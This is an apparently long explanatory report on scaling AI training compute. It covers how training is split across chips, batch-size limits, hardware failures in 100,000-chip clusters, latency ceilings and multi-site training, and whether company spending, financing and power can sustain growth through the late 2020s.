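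| By layers | A block of consecutive layers | The output of its last layer | Whenever text moves on to the next block |
| By experts | Some of the model's experts, parts that each process only some of the text | The values for each token, sent to the right expert | At nearly every layer |

Division by data is the easiest to extend. With *n* copies of the model, each copy has to receive

2 × number of parameters × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

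numbers per step, because the copies first add up their gradients and then distribute the total. This never exceeds two numbers per parameter, so the thousandth copy hardly adds to the traffic of the others. Chips can also send the gradients for one layer while they calculate those for the next, which hides much of the delay.

Splitting each layer's matrices across chips becomes less efficient as the number of chips grows. If four times as many chips share each matrix, each chip does a quarter of the arithmetic but still receives about half as much data as before, so the data per operation about doubles.

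When developers divide a run by layers, the later blocks have nothing to do until the earlier ones finish. Developers reduce this idle time by cutting the batch into *m* smaller pieces and sending them through one after another. With *p* blocks, the idle share of the time is

(*p* − 1) ÷ (*p* − 1 + *m*)

With 16 blocks and 16 pieces, chips are idle 48% of the time. With 256 pieces, they are idle less than 6% of the time, although chips use their arithmetic circuits less efficiently on very small pieces. Newer schedules fill nearly all the gaps with work that can wait. Dividing the model by experts can also leave chips idle, because if one expert receives twice as much text as the others, the others' chips have to wait for it.

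Meta combined these methods to train Llama 3.1 405B. According to *RAPID-LLM* (2025), Meta divided the last stage of the main training 8 ways within layers, 16 ways by layers and 8 ways by data. It also split each very long text among 16 chips. In total, this took 8 × 16 × 8 × 16 = 16,384 chips.

How developers divide the work among chips depends on how far apart the chips are. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Meta's network for more than 100,000 chips, a message between racks takes 7 times as long as one within a rack, and a message between buildings takes 30 times as long. Developers therefore split individual layers only among chips in the same server or rack, and split the data over longer distances. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that assigning servers at random causes a two- to threefold slowdown, even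 on a cluster of 512 chips.

### Amdahl's law and larger jobs

Amdahl's law limits extra chips in the same way as extra cores, as long as the job stays the same size. If a share *s* of the work has to run in sequence and *N* chips split the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one chip and one of those hours can't be split across chips. A hundred chips finish in 1 + 99/100 = 1.99 hours, which is only 50 times as fast. A thousand chips are 91 times as fast, and no number of chips can be 100 times as fast.

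In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with bigger computers usually run bigger jobs. If the part of the job that can be split grows a hundredfold along with the number of chips, the job takes 1 + 99 = 100 hours. A single chip would need 9,901 hours, so a hundred chips are now 99 times as fast. AI developers use extra chips this way, training larger models on more text with larger batches instead of repeating last year's run in less time.

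Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) measured both cases on Nvidia H100s in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters for 60 steps at a time and averaged their measurements over the last 50. When they kept the batch at 32 texts and went from 16 chips to 256, a 16-fold increase, training ran less than six times as fast. Utilisation fell from 40% to less than 15%, even with the best division of the work they could find for each number of chips.

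In the next test, the batch grew with the number of chips, so every chip always had two texts. Communication caused little slowdown up to 128 chips. Between 128 and 2,048 chips, each chip's speed fell by 37%, so 16 times the chips did about 10 times the work. The chips still drew nearly full power while they waited, 620 watts each compared with 658, so each unit of work used about 50% more electricity.

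Much of this loss came from how Fernandez and colleagues had divided the run. To save memory, each chip stored only part of the model and collected the rest from the others as needed, which took longer as the number of chips grew. When the team also split the layers among small groups of chips, fewer chips had to take part in each exchange. At 2,048 chips, this raised speed by 53% and power by only 30 watts per chip. Each chip would then work at about 96% of its speed in a 128-chip run.

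Faster chips can increase the waiting even if their number stays the same. Between Nvidia's A100 and H100, arithmetic speed more than tripled, but the speed of memory and of the links inside a server rose by only 50%. In the same study, utilisation fell from 60% to 41%, so the H100 delivered about 2.2 times the work of an A100. The newest chips may have the same problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a utilisation of 21% on Nvidia's B300, compared with about 38% for Llama 3.1 on H100s. By those figures, a B300 has 2.25 times the peak speed of an H100 but does only about 1.25 times the useful work. The chip is probably not the only cause of the lower utilisation, because Beam uses only some of its parameters for each token, which makes it harder to keep chips busy.

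### The critical batch size

Growing the batch keeps every chip busy, but the extra work isn't always useful. The gradient from a batch is an estimate based on a sample of text, and a larger sample makes it more accurate. Once the estimate is accurate enough to give a good direction for changing the model's weights, more examples add little.

In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a formula for this:

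progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + *B*crit ÷ *B*)

*B* is the batch size, and *B*crit is the critical batch size, at which a step makes half the progress that it would with unlimited examples. The formula gives these returns:

| Batch size (critical size = 1) | Progress per step (maximum = 1) | Gain from doubling the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.83× |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.33× |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.05× |

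A developer whose batch is far below the critical size can double both the chips and the batch and finish in little more than half the time. At ten times the critical size, the same doubling shortens the run by less than 5%. Measured utilisation would be high in both cases, because it counts all the arithmetic in a training step, whether or not the extra examples improve the model.

Fortunately for developers, the critical size grows. A better model has subtler errors left, and it takes more examples to detect them. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule that other researchers had fitted to experiments, in which

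critical batch size = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

For 152 billion tokens, the largest run in that study, the rule gives about 4 million tokens per batch. For 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the largest publicly known datasets in 2024, it gives 36 million. That is far beyond the experiments, but it isn't absurd, since people have speculated that GPT-4's batches reached 60 million tokens. Under this rule, training on a hundred times as much text allows batches only 9 times as large, so the run needs about 11 times as many sequential steps.

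Research on optimisers can also make large batches, and therefore extra chips, more useful. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, and for years most developers have used AdamW. *Muon* (2025) reports that a newer optimiser, Muon, needs 10% to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same quality, and that this advantage holds or grows beyond the critical size. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that AdamW quickly became unstable as batches grew, while Muon continued to train well, especially when the researchers started with small batches and enlarged them early in the run. The critical size therefore depends partly on the training method.

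### Failures

If every chip is equally likely to fail, doubling the number of chips halves the average time between failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every 3.1 hours, in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes 148 of the interruptions to faulty graphics chips. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have an interruption about every 30 minutes.

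In an ordinary run, any failure stops every chip. Engineers replace the broken part, and all the chips go back to the last saved copy of the model. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe what this did to Meta's efficiency. On about 32,000 chips, the company lost only 3% to 5% of its time. At 100,000, they expect a failure every 18 minutes. Recovery also slows down with size, partly because re-establishing the connections between chips takes about 200 seconds with 98,000 chips and 17 seconds with 16,000. A full recovery takes up to 10 minutes, so the share of time left for training is

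(18 − 10) ÷ 18 ≈ 44%

Their solution was to let most of the cluster carry on. They divided 98,000 H100s in four buildings into 12 copies of a model with several trillion parameters. When they deliberately shut down one copy, the other 11 continued without it, and it later rejoined by fetching the current parameters from them. The whole cluster stood still for about three minutes in total. In each 18-minute period, all the copies would then work for 8 minutes and 11 of them for another 7:

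(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%

The chips ran at about 45% of peak speed while training. With stoppages included, utilisation would be 36% with the new method and 20% with the old one.

Salpekar and colleagues could run only one short test at full size, so they checked the effect on quality with much smaller models on 256 chips. Removing and restoring copies made no distinguishable difference to the final quality of those models. The three minutes should also come down, since a software bug and a system for smoothing power use accounted for half of that time.

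The expected rate of one failure every 18 minutes may be too high for a cluster that has been running for a while. Meta's 32,000-chip job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips, with eight per server, would have a failure about every 50 minutes. Even the old method would then leave 80% of the time for training, and the new one about 93%. New clusters probably fail more often until engineers have found the bad parts.

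Some faults slow a chip or a network link without stopping it, which makes every other chip wait at each step. Slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average, according to *MCCL* (2026), and those caused by faulty hardware often last longer.

### How large a run can get before data movement limits it

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a model to find out when moving data would make larger runs inefficient. For a run of a given size, their program searches through the possible ways of dividing it and finds the smallest cluster that can finish within three months. They assume that:

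- developers train on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of compute;
- batches start at around 4 million tokens and grow slowly, with the sixth root of compute;
- chips never fail, and text divides evenly among experts.

For models that use all their parameters for every token, trained on H100s in servers of eight, utilisation drops to 80% of what a single chip can sustain when the run reaches about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 40 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, and five times that of the three-month run on a one-gigawatt site in the section on costs. Larger runs are still possible, but utilisation then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling the chips gives 1.6 to 1.7 times the compute.

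A harder limit comes from latency, the minimum delay for even the smallest operation. They assume 9 microseconds for a matrix multiplication and the communication that follows it. A model with 100 layers needs at least 400 of these in sequence for each step, two per layer in each direction, and the calculation then runs as follows:

1. Each step takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
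2. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such steps.
3. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, it can have 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
5. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in total.

More chips cannot push a run past this ceiling unless one of the assumptions changes. Doubling the batch size or halving the latency quadruples it, because a developer who can train on twice as many tokens can also use twice as many parameters. Epoch AI made a similar calculation in 2024, assuming much larger batches, longer delays and runs of up to nine months, and got a range of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP.

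Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also changed their assumptions one at a time to see how far the point of falling utilisation would move:

| Change | Utilisation starts to fall at |
|---|---|
| None (H100s in servers of eight) | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Links between all chips as fast as those inside a server | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both of these | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Batches that grow with the cube root of compute | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

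Since then, Nvidia's Blackwell racks have raised the number of chips joined by fast links from eight to 72. This matters most for mixture-of-experts models, since all the chips that share the experts can now fit in one rack, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) points out. SkyPilot, which sells software for placing jobs on racks, says in *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler* that running the same job over the slower network between servers can cut performance by 43%. But the fast links help only with traffic that stays inside one rack, and Blackwell chips are faster than H100s, so they need more data per second to stay busy.

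Batches may also grow faster than the model's main case assumes. If parameters and tokens grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a batch size that scales with tokens to the power of 0.47 scales with compute to the power of about 0.24. This is between the sixth root in the main case and the cube root in the last row of the table. The first serious losses from data movement are therefore likely to come somewhat above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but the estimate is too sensitive to batch size to give an exact point.

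Money may run out before latency becomes a problem. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

### Training across several sites

Developers who can't get enough power in one place can train a model at several sites. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks for this. If each site holds complete copies of the model, only gradients have to travel between sites, once per step.

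Distance alone is not a serious obstacle. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre fibre-optic loop connecting data centres across the United States. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to go around it, and combining the gradients takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run could still fit in about 240 million steps, enough for 6 × 10³¹ FLOP with batches of 60 million tokens.

The capacity of the links matters more. For a model with 16 trillion parameters and 8 bits per gradient, a connection of 51.2 terabits per second (one large network switch in 2024) needs

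2 × 16 trillion × 8 bits ÷ 51.2 trillion bits per second = 5 seconds

for each step. Epoch AI calculated that this would limit a 300-day run to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers can install more switches and fibre, however, and Epoch AI expected links of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second to be feasible by 2030, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The cost would be modest next to that of the chips.

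Developers can also exchange data less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version in which slow or failed sites don't hold up the rest. In tests with a 5-billion-parameter model, it needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary division by data and produced an equally good model. In a simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds, the system still spent 88% of its time on useful training. But a frontier model is hundreds of times larger than the one tested, and combining the copies less often might harm it in ways that a small model doesn't show.

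Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, is easier to spread out. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and a central group of chips, the trainer, adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Chips working on different attempts don't need to communicate with each other. If a model with a trillion parameters makes 10,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each, the text takes up 4 gigabytes at 4 bytes per token, while one set of 16-bit gradients takes up 2,000 gigabytes.

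The trainer still has to send the new parameters to every site, another 2,000 gigabytes. But the sites can keep using the old version until the new one arrives, as long as attempts from a slightly outdated model are still useful. Some waiting remains, because hard tasks can take hours and, as *Beam Model Technical Report* notes, the trainer can run only as fast as finished attempts reach it. The chips that write the attempts also have low utilisation, because memory speed limits them as it does in other inference.

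### What the losses add to the cost

If cost rises in proportion to the number of chips, the cost of each unit of useful work rises by the same factor that work per chip falls. The table applies this to measurements by Fernandez et al. and Salpekar et al. The calculation for Meta's clusters assumes that chips are equally fast between failures and that the smaller cluster loses 4% of its time.

| | Chips | Useful work | Cost per unit of work |
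|---|---|---|---|
| 128 to 2,048 chips, divided by data only | 16× | 10× | 1.6× |
| The same, with layers also split | 16× | 15× | 1.04× |
| 32,000 to 98,000 chips, every failure stops all | 3.1× | 1.4× | 2.2× |
| The same, each failure stops one copy | 3.1× | 2.6× | 1.2× |

The losses in the top and bottom rows both work out to about 11% per doubling of chips. At that rate, twice as many chips give 1.78 times the compute, and a developer who wants ten times the compute needs 16 times as many chips.

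That is probably too pessimistic for the past decade, since utilisation in Epoch AI's data held steady or rose slightly while clusters grew many times larger. Engineers improved efficiency at least as fast as larger clusters reduced it, so cost grew roughly in proportion to compute. But they had to keep improving their methods. Tripling the cluster with the methods that worked well for Meta at 32,000 chips would have more than doubled the cost of each useful operation.

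## Whether spending can keep rising

Most of the growth in training compute comes from increased spending, so it can last only as long as developers' budgets keep growing. Researchers have made at least two forecasts that cost would end the trend, and both are now old enough to check.

### Two forecasts and how they did

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, started from OpenAI's finding that the compute of the largest experiments doubled every 3.5 months, or grew tenfold in about a year. Computing became ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so by Carey's calculation the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.13 to 1.39 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including trial runs. The most a company could spend on one experiment was $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Google or Amazon. The time left was therefore

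log₁₀($20 billion ÷ $10 million) × (1.13 to 1.39 years) ≈ 3.7 to 4.6 years

On this estimate, companies would fall behind the trend between early 2022 and early 2023. The forum post *On AI and Compute* gives a shorter time of two and a half years. The US government could keep up with the trend until 2023 or 2024 by spending 1% of GDP, the share it spent on the Manhattan Project. Carey's formula has a small error, treating the 0.97 years that a tenfold increase takes as 0.97 tenfold increases a year. With this corrected, the range for companies becomes 3.5 to 4.2 years.

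In *AI and Compute*, a report for CSET, Lohn and Musser (2022) also extrapolated training costs, assuming that compute doubled every 3.4 months and was rented at the price of Google's chips. At the end of 2021, a model on this trend would have needed about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost over $450 million. The extrapolated cost passes that of the search for the Higgs boson, about $13 billion, in May 2023, and US GDP in June 2026. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would pass GDP only 11 months later.

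Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest. They thought it might have broken already, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted. They also expected chips to run short. By the end of 2025, a model on the trend would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

Both forecasts were right that the trend would break. Training compute has since grown by a factor of 4 or 5 a year, down from about 11. Had the old trend continued, training compute would have reached Grok 4's level in the second half of 2022 and been about 1,000 times higher than that by July 2025, when Grok 4 was released.

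Growth in training compute slowed around 2018, but probably not because of cost. The largest experiment at that time cost about $10 million, 1/2,000 of Carey's spending limit for a company. OpenAI's small sample had probably also made the earlier growth look faster than it was.

Budgets then rose much further than either forecast implied. Amazon expects to invest $220 billion in 2026, more than Carey thought the US government could spend on one experiment. Anthropic, which didn't exist in 2018, spends about twice as much on computing each year as Carey's limit for a company. These totals cover many projects, but they are high enough that a large company could fund a $20 billion run. Lohn and Musser expected future progress to depend much more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on large increases in compute. Efficiency did improve, but developers also kept making their largest runs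 much bigger.

### What companies spend in late 2026

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Large cloud companies own many of the data centres that AI developers rent. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared capital spending (on buildings and equipment) at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with the cash their operations bring in. Since spring 2023, spending had grown about 70% a year and cash from operations about 23%. Extending both trends, Epoch AI projected that spending would overtake this cash around the third quarter of 2026.

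The results for that quarter fit the projection. The table gives free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending. The free cash flow figures come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese report on the companies' results. The spending plans come from Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*.

| | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Planned capital spending for the year | When Epoch AI's trend turned negative |
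|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion | mid-2026 |
| Alphabet (Google) | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion | early 2027 |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion | third quarter of 2028 |
| Total | −$26.1 billion | $720–740 billion | |

Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative earlier than the companies' own trends implied. A $5.2 billion European Union fine reduced Alphabet's free cash flow, but it would have been negative without the fine. It was also negative in the previous quarter, for the first time since the company's 2004 stock market listing, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft's free cash flow might have been lower if outside suppliers had delivered some data-centre capacity on time.

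All of these companies were still profitable. A company can make a profit while its free cash flow is negative, because it pays for a server at once but spreads the price over several years in its accounts. Over the twelve months to September, the four companies together still had $62 billion of free cash flow, 70% less than a year before.

Computing infrastructure made up about 1.5% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from an average of 0.7% from 2015 to 2022, according to *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026). Infrastructure for AI accounted for about 0.8% of GDP. Epoch AI calculated this by adding the amount by which computer spending exceeded its earlier trend, spending on data-centre construction, and an estimate for networks.

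In *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, Klein (2026) calculates a higher share, about 2%, by dividing the capital spending of five cloud companies by US output. That spending includes data centres abroad and investments unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, so the 2% is a less useful measure of how much of the American economy goes into computing.

### Why the money might hold out

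Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its spending on computing. For 2025, Epoch AI cites a company projection of $4.5 billion in revenue, and it estimates that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing, about one and a half times as much, according to Awesome Capital (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was $16.95 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and computing cost just under 60% of that. A company that can pay for computing out of revenue can keep increasing its spending for longer than one that depends on investors.

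Customers also seem to want more than the industry can supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold, though it warns that the two are hard to compare. Cloud sales also suggest strong demand. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% from a year earlier, Microsoft's 48% and Google's 103%.

Developers can borrow against future revenue, so they don't need the full price of a data centre in cash. For example, in November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, the company announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan.

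About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems:

1. Investors lend the money to a company set up for the purpose, in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.
2. That company buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money by having the equipment sold or leased to someone else.

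Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has promised to cover most remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise and charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest part Broadcom backs. The gap overstates the value of Broadcom's promise because these investors are also repaid last.

Even the higher rate would not make computing much more expensive. Repaying $24 billion in five equal yearly instalments costs $5.7 billion a year at 5.75% and $6.1 billion at 8.5%, a difference of less than 8%. A developer can therefore afford the higher rate that nervous lenders charge, as long as they are still willing to lend.

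Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. A smaller cloud company, Fluidstack, rents the buildings and supplies them to Anthropic, and Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. This is convincing for the next year or two, especially since investors agreed to much of the debt before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. It is less clear that this kind of financing can grow as fast as computing has. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. Broadcom could lose up to $29 billion on the first deal, so supporting 20 such deals could expose it to as much as $580 billion, less whatever developers had already repaid. Fitzgerald reports that Google also has obligations, with $924 billion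 of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and similar commitments.

### Why it might not

The research firm Gartner (2026) calculated that the owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced investments, financing costs and a 12% return. It expects them to get at most $3.6 trillion. In *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*, Gibson (2026) describes spending of nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030.

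Those totals imply surprisingly slow growth. If spending starts at $1 trillion and grows by a constant factor *x* each year, then

*x* + *x*² + *x*³ + *x*⁴ = 6

which gives *x* ≈ 1.17. Gartner therefore expects poor returns even if investment grows by only 17% a year. If investment kept growing 70% a year, the same four years would cost about $18 trillion, and revenue would have to be far higher to justify it.

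Gartner probably overstates the gap, though. Its calculation seems to include all of owners' spending on equipment in 2029 and 2030, but only the revenue they earn from it before 2031. Gartner thinks the owners could reach a 12% return at the end of 2032 at the earliest, which would make the investment disappointing but not a total loss. Forecasts of AI revenue are also very uncertain when one developer's sales can grow 12-fold in a year.

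Gartner accepts that the largest cloud companies could pay for AI out of their other businesses for years, but it predicts that over 80% of the smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips will stop operating independently by 2030. This matters for developers too, because companies like Fluidstack are intermediaries between them and lenders.

Investors have become less patient. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% in a day in July, after it raised its spending plans, and 12.6% on 29 October, its largest one-day fall ever. Amazon's shares also fell after its results, even though cloud sales were growing quickly (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*). Meta's shares fell too, but 王 reports that investors welcomed Microsoft's results because cloud growth and cash flow were both better than expected.

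A lower share price doesn't reduce a company's cash, but it makes raising money by selling new shares more expensive. So far the companies have made only small changes to their plans, and they say they will spend more in 2027. Fitzgerald expects the four in the table to spend about $1 trillion that year, some 37% more than in 2026. That growth rate would be about half the recent one. The rating agency S&P expects six of the largest investors in data centres to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029.

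Anthropic's accounts also show how quickly computing costs can turn a profit into a loss. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term compute (Rijo, 2026). Its revenue growth slowed in the same quarter (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing. Even spread over ten years, this would be about $90 billion a year, more than its annual revenue at the third quarter's pace. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its cash at $131 billion. If it had no revenue, that would pay for more than three years of computing at $40 billion a year, but only about 15 months if the bill kept quadrupling every year.

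### How soon one run would reach a limit

Carey's method still works with newer numbers. If the cost of a training run grows 3.5 times a year, the time until it reaches a limit is

years = ln(limit ÷ cost today) ÷ ln 3.5

Developers rarely publish the cost of a run, so any projection of spending has to start from a guess at the current cost. At the price worked out earlier for a one-gigawatt site, a run of Grok 4's size would cost about $0.3 billion. GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million. If costs have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023, a frontier run now costs about $1 billion, and if they have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, it costs over $4 billion.

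For the limit, Software Strategies Blog gives 1% of US GDP in 2026 as $326.4 billion. There is some precedent for spending that much on one project, but not for spending much more. NASA's budget peaked at about 0.55% of GDP during the Apollo programme, on Carey's figures. (Lohn and Musser give 2.2% for Apollo, which seems too high.)

| Limit on the cost of one run | Starting from $0.3 billion | From $1 billion | From $4 billion |
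|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of US GDP ($33 billion) | 3.7 years | 2.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 1% of US GDP ($326 billion) | 5.6 years | 4.6 years | 3.5 years |
| All of US GDP ($32.6 trillion) | 9.3 years | 8.3 years | 7.2 years |

On the middle estimate, one training run would cost 1% of GDP in mid-2031. A tenfold error in the starting cost would move that date by less than two years, and GDP growth of 5% a year would delay it by about two months. The growth rate of costs matters more. If costs grew 2.4 times a year, the cost of a run would take 6.6 years to reach 1% of GDP instead of 4.6.

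These are amortised costs, and buying the machines costs much more. In the earlier one-gigawatt example, the site cost about 18 times as much as a three-month run on it. A three-month run that cost 1% of GDP would therefore need a site worth about 18% of GDP. If nobody will put more than 1% of GDP into one site, a three-month run can cost at most $18 billion. Starting from $1 billion, the cost of a run would reach that limit in 2.3 years, in early 2029. A site costing 1% of GDP would equal about two thirds of the country's annual investment in all computing infrastructure, at the rate of early 2026. Developers could postpone reaching the limit by training for longer or by combining several sites with different owners.

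A company's total computing bill is larger than the cost of a single training run because it also covers experiments, smaller models and customers' use of finished models. If Anthropic's frontier runs cost $1 billion each, one run accounts for 2.5% of the $40 billion a year the company now spends on computing. If that total kept quadrupling every year, it would reach 1% of US GDP in a year and a half, about three years before the cost of a single run would.

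Slower growth in a developer's total computing budget may not immediately slow the growth of its largest training runs, because the developer can move computing from other work to training. If Anthropic's budget grew by only 40% a year from now on, close to what Fitzgerald expects of the cloud companies, while the cost of its largest run kept growing 3.5-fold each year, one run would use up the entire budget in about four years. The practical limit would come sooner, because Anthropic also needs chips to run its models for customers, which is how it earns most of its revenue.

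## How fast training compute grows if spending or power levels off

If developers stop raising their budgets, training compute will keep growing, but only as fast as a dollar buys more of it. Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, estimated how large this slowdown would be. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, compared the systems that developers used or planned for their largest training runs in 2022, 2024 and 2026, then extended the trend:

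| | Chips | Peak 16-bit speed, FLOP/s | Cost of the system | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 (Grok 3, GPT-4.5) | 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 (Abilene) | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 (projected) | | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |

The training compute figures for the later systems are based on assumed runs of three and a half months at 40% utilisation. By Nesov's figures, speed grew by a factor of 3.55 a year, the cost of a system by 2.35 and price-performance by about 1.4. Nesov thought a $140 billion system in 2028 was just about plausible. At the same pace, a system would cost $770 billion in 2030, and probably nobody would pay that unless AI had become an enormous commercial success.

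Without further increases in spending, growth falls to the 1.4 times a year that comes from better price-performance. Computing speed rises about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028 in the projection. At the slower rate, repeating that rise takes

ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

or until about 2050.

### Checking the projection

Nesov's arithmetic is mostly right. The systems became 153 times as fast from 2022 to 2026, slightly less than his figure of 160, but the rate is still about 3.5 times a year. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in price-performance gives only 3.3 times a year (2.35 × 1.42), because growth was slower in the second half of the period. At 3.3 times a year, the 2028 system would reach 1.2 × 10²² FLOP/s, and the six-year rise would be about 1,700-fold. Repeating that rise at 1.4 times a year would take 22 years, so the correction makes little difference.

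Training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year, faster than Nesov's 3.55. Nesov's figure covers only the speed of systems, and training runs have also become about 1.4 times as long each year. Multiplying 3.55 by 1.4 gives almost exactly 5.

Nesov's forecast for 2026 was accurate, if slightly low. It described a system equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, and xAI's Colossus 2 had reached 1.5 million by November 2026. In Epoch AI's data, the largest system in September 2024 was equivalent to 100,000 H100s, the same as Nesov's 2024 system. The largest system therefore grew 15-fold in 26 months, or about 3.5 times a year. The cost forecast was also about right. At $38 billion per gigawatt including buildings, Abilene's 824 megawatts of computing equipment would cost about $31 billion, or $20 billion without the buildings.

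The 2028 system looks less likely to arrive on time. It would be the equivalent of 15 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million in January 2028. Nesov had already conceded in the comments that a two-gigawatt system was more likely for 2028 than the five gigawatts the trend required. Developers could still combine several sites, and forecasts of the largest site have tended to be too low. An earlier Epoch AI article argued that compute growth would slow because bigger clusters take longer to build, and it forecast Hyperion only for late 2029 or 2030.

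### The reply from the supply side

One commenter suggested starting from chip production instead of budgets:

training compute = speed per unit of chip area × chip area produced × share used in the run × length of the run

For the next three years, the commenter expected the first three factors to grow 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5 times a year, or about 3.3 times a year together. The share can't grow forever, and growth in production would slow once AI had used up the spare capacity in existing factories. In the long run, the commenter expected production to grow 1.3 times a year and speed per unit of area 1.2 times, or about 1.55 times a year together.

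The commenter first suspected that Nesov's figure was lower because Nesov treated Nvidia's profit margin as fixed, when weaker demand should force it down. Nesov replied that even if 60% of a system's cost were avoidable margin, removing it would make a budget go 2.5 times as far, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three. On Bernstein's figures, the reduction is only about a year. A fall in margins before 2028 would also speed up growth while budgets were still rising, making the later slowdown look sharper.

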